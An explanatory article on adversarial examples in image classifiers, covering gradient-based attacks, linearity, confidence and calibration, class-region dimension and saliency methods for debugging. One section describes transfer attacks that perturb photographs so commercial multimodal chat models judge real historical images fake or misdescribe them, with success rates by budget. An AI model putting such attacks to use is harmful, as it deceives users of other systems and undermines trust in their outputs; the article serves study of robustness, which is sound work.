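# Adversarial Examples and Why Confident Misclassifications Are Hard to Explain to a Human Debugger

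## Adversarial examples and what a debugger needs to know

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a neural network labels it differently, though a person would still give it the original label. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The network often gives the wrong label with high confidence. These errors are hard to debug because the usual tools for showing what a network relied on often produce nothing a person can use.

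The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. No number in the input changed by more than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change exists only in the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and leaves the 8-bit version of the picture unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues also report that GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone, at full strength, "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern is not a faint image of a gibbon, or at least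 not one that GoogLeNet labels as a gibbon.

### From pixels to a confident label

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps and ends with one raw score per class, the logit $z_c(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

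$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. In the panda case, the percentages imply that the logit for "panda" was at least $\ln(0.577/0.423) \approx 0.3$ above the logit for "gibbon" before the change and at least $\ln(0.993/0.007) \approx 5.0$ below it afterwards. (The 0.007 here is the probability left over for all other classes and is unrelated to the 0.007 above.) The smallest change in this difference that could have produced the reported numbers is a little over 5.

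Training lowers a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights using the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. The same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value $x_i$ rises. An attacker uses this second gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

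The difference between the altered and the original image is the perturbation $\delta$, and a norm measures its size. Most work on images uses the max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, which is the largest change to any single value. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest max norm the attacker is allowed. A common choice is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The max norm does not depend on how many values change. If all 150,528 values change by 0.007, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is about 2.7, about the same as if only seven values had changed by a whole unit.

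With these pieces, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a successful attack on an image $x$ with correct label $c^*$ by two conditions:

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x + \delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

The subscript $p$ marks the choice of norm. Neither condition tests whether a person would keep the original label. The budget is a proxy for that, and how well it works depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, on the MNIST handwritten digits. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. A change of that size would be obvious in a photograph. The definition also does not require the model to be confident, so an image that only just crosses into another class counts.

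### Two ways to find a perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value in the image goes up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, except where the gradient is zero. The formula includes the label to move away from, "panda", but no target label, so "gibbon" was not chosen in advance.

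Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical recent set-up, with a random starting point within the budget, 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, and clipping to keep every value a valid brightness.

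Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this attack on single images from up to 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, but the perturbations they found were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. One image therefore has many damaging perturbations that share almost nothing as pixel patterns, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a single pattern that causes an error.

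### Four things that resemble adversarial examples

The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size, so random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) to MNIST digits. People could hardly read the digits, but 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

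The boundary is less clear than those numbers suggest, though. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors under noise and adversarial errors are two forms of one phenomenon. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large general-purpose vision models from OpenAI and Meta and found them generally not robust to ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and brightness adjustment. A debugger is still better off with errors caused by ordinary edits, because the cause can be named, such as increased brightness.

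*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used evolutionary algorithms, which mutate images and keep the highest-scoring ones, to produce static and abstract patterns that networks labelled as digits or familiar objects with up to 99.99% confidence. These images have no original and no correct label, so the definition above does not apply to them. They can also be easier to interpret than the panda, because a person who is told the label can often begin to see where it came from. The evolved "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white.

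Unaltered photographs fool classifiers too. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded many photographs, discarded those a standard network classified correctly, and hand-picked clear ones from the rest. The network DenseNet-121 classified about 2% of the resulting 7,500 images correctly, while the team estimated that people would get about 90% right. Despite the paper's title, these images were not perturbed, so a debugger has no clean versions to compare them with. But the team could often suggest a cause in plain words, such as the network associating snow with "shovel" or a hummingbird feeder with "hummingbird".

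The last look-alike is the adversarial patch, which is plainly visible. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a sticker that fools a classifier in almost any scene. With the sticker on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The panda attack changed the whole image very slightly, but a patch attack can change a small area by any amount, so a debugger can point to the sticker.

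### Origins, and the models still affected

Spammers were disguising suspicious words long before anyone attacked an image classifier. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues took the step to gradient-based attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online copy dated 2017). They attacked support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and small neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score within a maximum distance of the original sample. Their practical target was a detector of malicious PDF files. As an illustration, they altered a handwritten 3 so that it was classified as a 7, an example that users can rerun with their software library, *AdversariaLib* (2016). They also advised attackers to push past the decision boundary to a confident error, because a small shift of the threshold would undo an attack that stopped at the boundary. Some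 of the confidence in adversarial errors therefore comes from attackers optimising for it.

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in the same year. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen label, and made the network AlexNet classify a series of unrelated photographs as "ostrich". Many of their adversarial digits also fooled networks with other designs or entirely different training images, though the rates ranged from 2% to 87% for pairs of small digit classifiers. Such transfer would be hard to explain if the errors were a fluke of one training run, which is the easiest diagnosis.

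Standard image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues tested one with almost 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Multimodal chat models, which take images along with text, are also vulnerable, even though their makers keep the weights and gradients private. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain projected gradient descent on public models and relied on the altered images to transfer to the chat models. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, mostly at 8/255, so that the public models' internal representations of them resembled that of the phrase "fake news". When asked whether the photographs were real, Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials,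 GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and a Gemini 3 model in all of them.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the budget on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as a success if another language model judged the description of the altered picture close enough to that of a target picture.

| Budget | Average success rate, six commercial models |
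|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 81.4% |

More reasoning before the answer did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high reasoning setting. The panda example also still works on chat models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe a perturbed panda as a dog. Users of these models see fluent prose instead of the probability that GoogLeNet gave, and a debugger outside the company has no logits or gradients to inspect.

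### The debugger's four questions

A debugger is a person who examines a model's error to find its cause and remove it. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an expert doing this with full access to the network and a tool for viewing its neurons. The image was again a panda, and the network labeled it "guenon monkey". The expert found that neurons that respond to a panda's face had not activated. This explained why the network missed "panda", but not why it chose "monkey", so the expert compared the image with real monkey photographs. Neurons for a guenon's face were active, although the picture shows no monkey face. In a later version of the case, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the expert found the layer where the network's responses to the original and adversarial panda images diverged, and concluded that the root cause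 was a failure to detect the boundary between black and white fur.

This is about as good as such an investigation gets, but it doesn't explain why the neurons failed to detect a boundary that is plainly visible in the altered picture. A complete diagnosis would have to answer four questions.

1. Where in the input does the cause lie? Subtracting the original from the altered image does not tell, because after a one-step attack practically every value differs by the same amount. Outside the laboratory the debugger may not have the original at all.
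2. What property of the input is it? A location is not yet a cause. The debugger needs a description, like "snow in the background", that another person could check on other images.
3. Why does the model rely on that property? It may predict the right label across the training data, or it may be a by-product of how the network stores what it has learned, and the two call for different remedies.
4. What change would remove the error? The change may be to the data, the training or the network, and it has to deal with more than the one perturbation in hand, given how many others the same image admits.

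## How changes too small to see produce a confident wrong answer

The simplest explanation of how an invisible perturbation could make a model confidently classify the panda as a gibbon is that an image has so many values that small changes to all of them can add up.

### Adding up ten thousand small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$ changes the logit by the weighted sum of the perturbation:

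$$w^\top (x + \delta) = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ gets the largest increase by raising every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Each value then adds $\epsilon |w_i|$ to the logit. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the total is

$$w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

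The budget does not limit how many values change, so the effect on the logit can grow with image size while the visible change stays the same.

A toy classifier sorts grey images of 100 by 100 pixels into two classes, A and B. It has $n = 10{,}000$ weights, each either +0.1 or −0.1, so $m = 0.1$. It computes a single logit $z$, and the probability of B is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the two-class form of softmax. One image of class A has $z = -5$, so the classifier gives B a probability of 0.7%. An attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon = 0.01$, about two and a half brightness steps out of 255, in the direction that raises $z$. The logit rises by $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 10$.

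| Change per pixel | Logit | Probability of B (the wrong class) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0.0025 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 0.005 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.0075 | +2.5 | 92.4% |
| 0.01 | +5 | 99.3% |

An attacker who can change an input enough to reach the decision boundary needs only to double that change to make the classifier as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one.

The toy classifier also shows why random noise of the same size does so little harm. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the 10,000 contributions of ±0.001 mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\epsilon m \sqrt{n} = 0.1$, so the logit typically stays within about 0.1 of −5 and the probability of B stays at about 0.7%. The attack moves the logit $\sqrt{n} = 100$ times as far as this typical noise because the attacker knows the signs of the weights.

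Each pixel contributed only 0.001 to a shift of 10, so a heatmap would show no pixel as more responsible than any other. Restoring any thousand pixels to their original values would lower the logit only from 5 to 4, and the classifier would still assign B a probability of 98%.

The formula overstates the shift's growth a little, because it holds $m$ fixed as $n$ grows. Models with larger inputs usually have smaller weights, since otherwise the logits of ordinary images would grow too. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the shift still grows, but with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$.

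Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a logistic regression classifier, a linear model, on handwritten 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the perturbed ones, at a budget of 0.25. For a linear model, the one-step attack finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. That perturbation is just the signs of the weights, so anyone can print it as a picture. They report that a person cannot readily see how the picture relates to 3s and 7s. So even complete knowledge of a model this simple does not let a debugger name the property that caused the error.

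### How linear real networks are

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough to be vulnerable to such small changes. Designers favour components such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The main evidence for the argument was how well the one-step attack worked. In the table's maxout networks, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training means training a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, with new ones generated throughout training.

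| Classifier and data | Budget | Error under attack | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network, MNIST, trained with random noise | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST, after adversarial training | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

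The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images, so it can't be compared directly with a brightness range of 0 to 1. Training with random noise barely helped, as expected from the toy classifier. Adversarial training removed four fifths of the errors, but the network's average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

They also followed a single handwritten 4 along the attack direction and plotted the ten logits. The logits changed in long straight segments, and the wrong labels held over wide ranges. Adversarial examples therefore seem to fill broad regions, and any perturbation that overlaps enough with the gradient will land in one. This helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights. When the maxout network and the shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial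 digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging over many networks does not remove the problem either, since an attack on an ensemble of twelve still produced a 91.1% error rate.

The claim of near-linearity has held up less well than the arithmetic. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, because each ReLU is linear on either side of zero. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) built a tool that finds every point on the straight line between two images where the network switches from one piece to another. They take the linear account to assume that an image and its adversarial version share a piece, which would mean no switching points between them, but they found many. The line also tended to contain more switching points than a line in a random direction. In one set of normally trained networks, the median was 1.36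 times as many per unit of length, though for about a quarter of the lines the attack direction had no more than the random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the gradient along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. This weakens the possible defense of the linear account that the pieces all have nearly the same slope. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Salvatore and colleagues add that recomputing the gradient should not help an attacker if the network is linear, yet attacks that recompute it work better than single-step attacks.

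The toy classifier is still worth keeping despite this, because its sum needs only thousands of small contributions in the same direction, and they can add up that way even while the slope keeps changing.

 

Small changes can flip a network's answer even when the network has not been trained. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) proves this for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with two classes and random weights. For a fixed input $x$ with $d$ values, most of them not close to zero, one gradient step flips the network's answer with at least 95% probability. The step's length is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, times a constant that depends on the design. For an image with 150,528 values, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.26%.

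The core of the proof is short. With high probability:

1. The network's output at $x$ is no larger in size than some constant $a$, and its sign is the answer.
2. The gradient at $x$ has a length of at least some constant $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$.

The slope therefore stays above $2C/3$ along the whole path, so following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$. This is more than $a$, so the output changes sign.

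Step 3 is a form of near-linearity, which Sotoudeh and Thakur looked for in trained networks but did not find, so the proof does not carry over to those networks as it stands. The proof also requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. A random network has no right answers, so a flip is not a mistake in the usual sense. But such a network has learned nothing from data, so a debugger cannot blame the flip on a misleading pattern in training images.

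### More pixels, smaller changes

If the sum over pixels matters, larger images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by scaling the same images to four sizes. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to sort by generator. They trained 192 networks, each on a single size, and measured the mean squared change an attacker needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their results for the most robust network at each size into a typical change per value, in brightness steps out of 255.

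| Images | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | about 6-fold |
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | about 15-fold |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | about 23-fold |

The number of pixels rises 39-fold between the two sizes. With weights that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the toy classifier would predict a 39-fold fall. The fall was smaller than that for the most robust networks, but about 130-fold for an undefended ResNet-50 on the AI-generated pictures. The direction of the effect agrees with the linear account, but the account does not predict its size.

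Making a network give a specific wrong label took a larger change to the image than making it give just any wrong label. But the difference was small and shrank for larger images, and the attack worked for every pair of classes tested. A debugger should therefore not read much into which wrong label the network gives.

Some theorists have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier. If a region fills less than half of a cube with very many dimensions, nearly every point in the cube is either outside the region or close to its edge. If the pictures of a class were spread fairly evenly over the cube of possible images, a tiny change could therefore push most of them out of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real pictures are far from evenly spread. They fitted a box around all the images of a class, and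 its volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of values per image grew. At such small volumes, the theoretical lower bound on the share of vulnerable images drops below zero, so it doesn't guarantee that any are vulnerable. The volumes are rough estimates, because the team had to flip, crop and otherwise vary a few hundred pictures per class to get the 30,000 it needed. Researchers still don't know whether larger images are more vulnerable because of geometry or because of how networks are built.

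### What the confidence figure measures

In the toy classifier, "99.3% confident" means only that the logit is 5. People read such a figure as a probability because training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which, on data like the training data, is lowest when the figure for each label matches how often that label is right.

Calibration is the agreement between the two. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $q$,

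$$\Pr(\text{label is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

This probability refers to images drawn from a particular source, usually the test set. Suppose a network labels 1,000 test images with 99% confidence and gets 990 right. Its calibration at that level is perfect. An attacker then perturbs those 990 images so that the network gives each a wrong label, again with 99% confidence. The network is now wrong on every perturbed image, but its calibration on the original images is still perfect. Calibration on ordinary data puts no limit on the error rate for images that someone has selected because the network gets them wrong.

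Recalibrating the network does not help. The common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the toy classifier's confidence falls from 99.3% to 92.4% for both the original image and the adversarial one.

High confidence on strange inputs is partly built into the ReLU design. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if one multiplies almost any input $x$ by a large enough number $\alpha$, the network's confidence in some class comes as close to 100% as one likes. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions and applies a single linear formula in each. A ray from the origin can enter each region only once, because the regions are convex, so it must eventually stay in one region for good.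 There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and constant of that region's formula. If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$, its confidence is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)^\top x + a_l - a_k}}$$

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence goes to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

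The theorem does not strictly apply to images, which cannot be scaled up without limit because brightness has a maximum, but the effect still appears. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the values to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a similar result with a maxout network trained on MNIST, which gave some digit a probability above 50% on 98.35% of pure noise images.

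A theorem about distant inputs cannot explain the panda image, which is very close to real photographs. But for both distant inputs and the panda, nothing in the model's design lowers its confidence when an input is unfamiliar.

### Low confidence as a warning

A debugger can't always catch adversarial examples by looking for low confidence. Hein and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. An ordinary network had a mean confidence of 94.9% on clean test images and 100.0% (rounded) on adversarial ones. They measured how well confidence separates the two groups with the AUROC, the chance that a random clean image gets a higher confidence than a random adversarial one. The network scored 0.034, where random guessing would score 0.5, so it was nearly always more confident on the adversarial image.

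One could reverse the rule and distrust very high confidence. That would catch these images, but an attacker who knew the rule could stop enlarging the change once the confidence looked normal. In the toy classifier, the attacker could stop at any confidence between 50% and 99.3%.

Training can make confidence more informative. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all classes on noise images, and also on the most confidence-raising perturbations of that noise. Test error did not suffer. The networks never saw adversarial versions of real images in training, yet their confidence on them fell:

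| Data | Mean confidence on adversarial images, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% → 85.4% | 0.358 → 0.692 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100.0% → 36.9% | 0.004 → 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% → 63.3% | 0.034 → 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% → 86.3% | 0.010 → 0.267 |

On CIFAR-10 this turns a misleading signal into a coin toss. Only on the two digit sets does low confidence become a usable hint.

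In one kind of model, the radial basis function (RBF) network, low confidence does warn of adversarial errors. An RBF network responds only to inputs close to stored reference points, so its confidence falls everywhere else. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a shallow one on 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions that resisted attack could not even fit their training data well. No network in these experiments combined low confidence on unfamiliar inputs with the accuracy that makes deep networks useful.

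### The region a network assigns to a class

If networks are confident about noise, the set of images they confidently assign to a class must contain a lot besides pictures of that class. Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure that set in March 2026. For a class $c$ and images with $D$ values between 0 and 1, they define it as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

They call it the network's perceptual manifold for the class, shortened here to "class region". To draw a sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly move it along the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, clipping the values to the valid range each time. They stop once the confidence passes 90%. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class.

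Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly $k$. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

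On CIFAR-10, where $D = 3{,}072$, the class regions of a standard network had a participation ratio of about 3,060, while real photographs of a class had about 10, or about 20 by the second measure. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the class regions of a standard ResNet-50 reached over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions at a threshold of 80%, compared with about 20 for the photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which is why the paper calls the mismatch between networks and people exponential.

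CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. In a control experiment on CLIP, the region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. Knowing that an image falls in such a region therefore tells you very little about what it shows.

To connect dimension with closeness, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in the cube of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

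$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The $1/6$ is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces that difference, so each adds $1/6$. In the other $d$ directions the ellipsoid extends towards the image, and only the part beyond its radius counts. For CIFAR-10 the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that spans all dimensions.

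That is a large drop, but it is not enough to produce an adversarial example, because a perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on all 3,072 values has a squared length of only about 3. The ellipsoid shows why more dimensions should bring a region closer, but it takes evidence from real networks to show that the region comes within an attacker's budget.

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. (Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack within the budget.) Both came out as expected:

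- Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust.
- The lower the dimension, the further a random image was from the region. The squared distance went from nearly zero to about 600.

Samples from the regions nearly always looked like noise. The exceptions came from the most robust networks, in the classes whose regions had the lowest dimensions. Samples from one network with 71% robust accuracy showed a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

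The relationship is looser in individual cases than in the averages. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for "frog", close to that of a network with no robustness. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. Standard networks often classify ordinary test images with more than 95% confidence, but robust ones have 60% to 70% confidence even when they are right, so the threshold selects only inputs on which they are unusually confident. This could explain some of the fall in dimension.

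### Whether the dimension comes from the noise

One objection is that the samples may simply keep the dimension of the random noise they start from, which varies in every direction. This is hard to dismiss because the reported figures are so close to those for pure noise. By the formula above, a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about $3072/(1 + 3072/10^6) \approx 3{,}063$, and the standard network's figure is about 3,060. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 130,800, also very near the reported value. Salvatore and colleagues describe the standard networks' samples as effectively white noise.

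So the figure of 3,060 mostly describes the starting images. It is still informative, because the samples are in the class region, and they can only have stayed so noisy if very small changes to the images were enough to make the network confident. The figure is better evidence that the region passes close to almost every noise image than it is of the region's shape.

The results from the robust networks answer part of the objection. Those searches started from the same noise and gave a dimension of about 250, so the procedure does not produce a high number for every network. But the low numbers are also ambiguous, because a long climb from noise may carry many samples to the same few patterns, whatever else the region contains. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from real photographs, though they did not report the dimension of those samples. The distances were slightly shorter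 than those from noise and closely correlated with them, which supports the claim about closeness.

An older method that uses no noise gives better evidence on dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) chose a target class and took a training image from a different class. They laid a random flat slice of $d$ dimensions through the image and searched only within that slice for an input that the network would assign to the target class. Two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space around them, as a line and a plane do in a room. So if slices of $d^*$ dimensions are just large enough to reach 50% confidence, the region of inputs assigned to the target class has an effective dimension of about $D - d^*$, where $D$ is the dimension of the whole input space. For every CIFAR-10 class, the effective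 dimension was more than 3,000 out of 3,072.

The finding that standard networks' class regions have high dimension therefore does not depend on starting from noise. However, the method as defined does not limit brightness, so some of the inputs it found may lie outside the range of real images, where the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies in full. The second method is also independent of the first, but Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli co-wrote both papers.

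Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more accurate and coped better with noise and other ordinary corruptions. Salvatore and colleagues later found that such networks were easier to attack. Both findings can be true, because resisting random damage is different from resisting a chosen perturbation, and the two teams compared different networks at different thresholds. But low dimension alone cannot make a network better, since networks that Fort and colleagues trained on randomly shuffled labels learned nothing that generalises, yet had lower-dimensional class regions than networks trained on the real labels.

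## What heatmaps show on adversarial images

To find which part of a picture caused an error, a debugger usually uses attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over the picture, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Heatmaps can work well on ordinary mistakes. If a network labels a winter street "shovel" and the heatmap highlights the snow, the debugger has a likely cause to investigate. Heatmaps tend to be much less informative on adversarial images, and the toy classifier shows why.

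### How the main methods compute a score

The oldest method uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but very close to a given image $x$ it behaves almost like a linear function, and the gradient supplies that function's weights:

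$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A saliency map uses only the sizes of the gradient of a class's logit, and for colour pictures it keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel. It marks the pixels where a small change would move that logit the most, which is nearly what an attacker wants to know. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of such a gradient.

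Gradient times input multiplies each gradient value by the pixel's brightness, giving $x_i \, \partial z_c / \partial x_i$. In a linear classifier, this is the pixel's term in the weighted sum, so the scores add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores generally don't add up this way in nonlinear networks.

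*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient travels back through the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation stops at a ReLU whose input was negative, because small changes to that input have no effect. Guided backpropagation also stops wherever the gradient arriving from above is negative, which removes units that lower the score. The pictures are much sharper, but they no longer show the true gradient.

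Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to handle regions where a function is flat. Their example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ alone determines the output. Confident predictions have a similar problem if the gradient is taken of the probability instead of the logit. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is about 38 times smaller at 99.3% than at 50%.

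The remedy is to choose a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any content, often a black one, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path to the input and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, so the score is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which is the whole output. With any number of inputs, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the average takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

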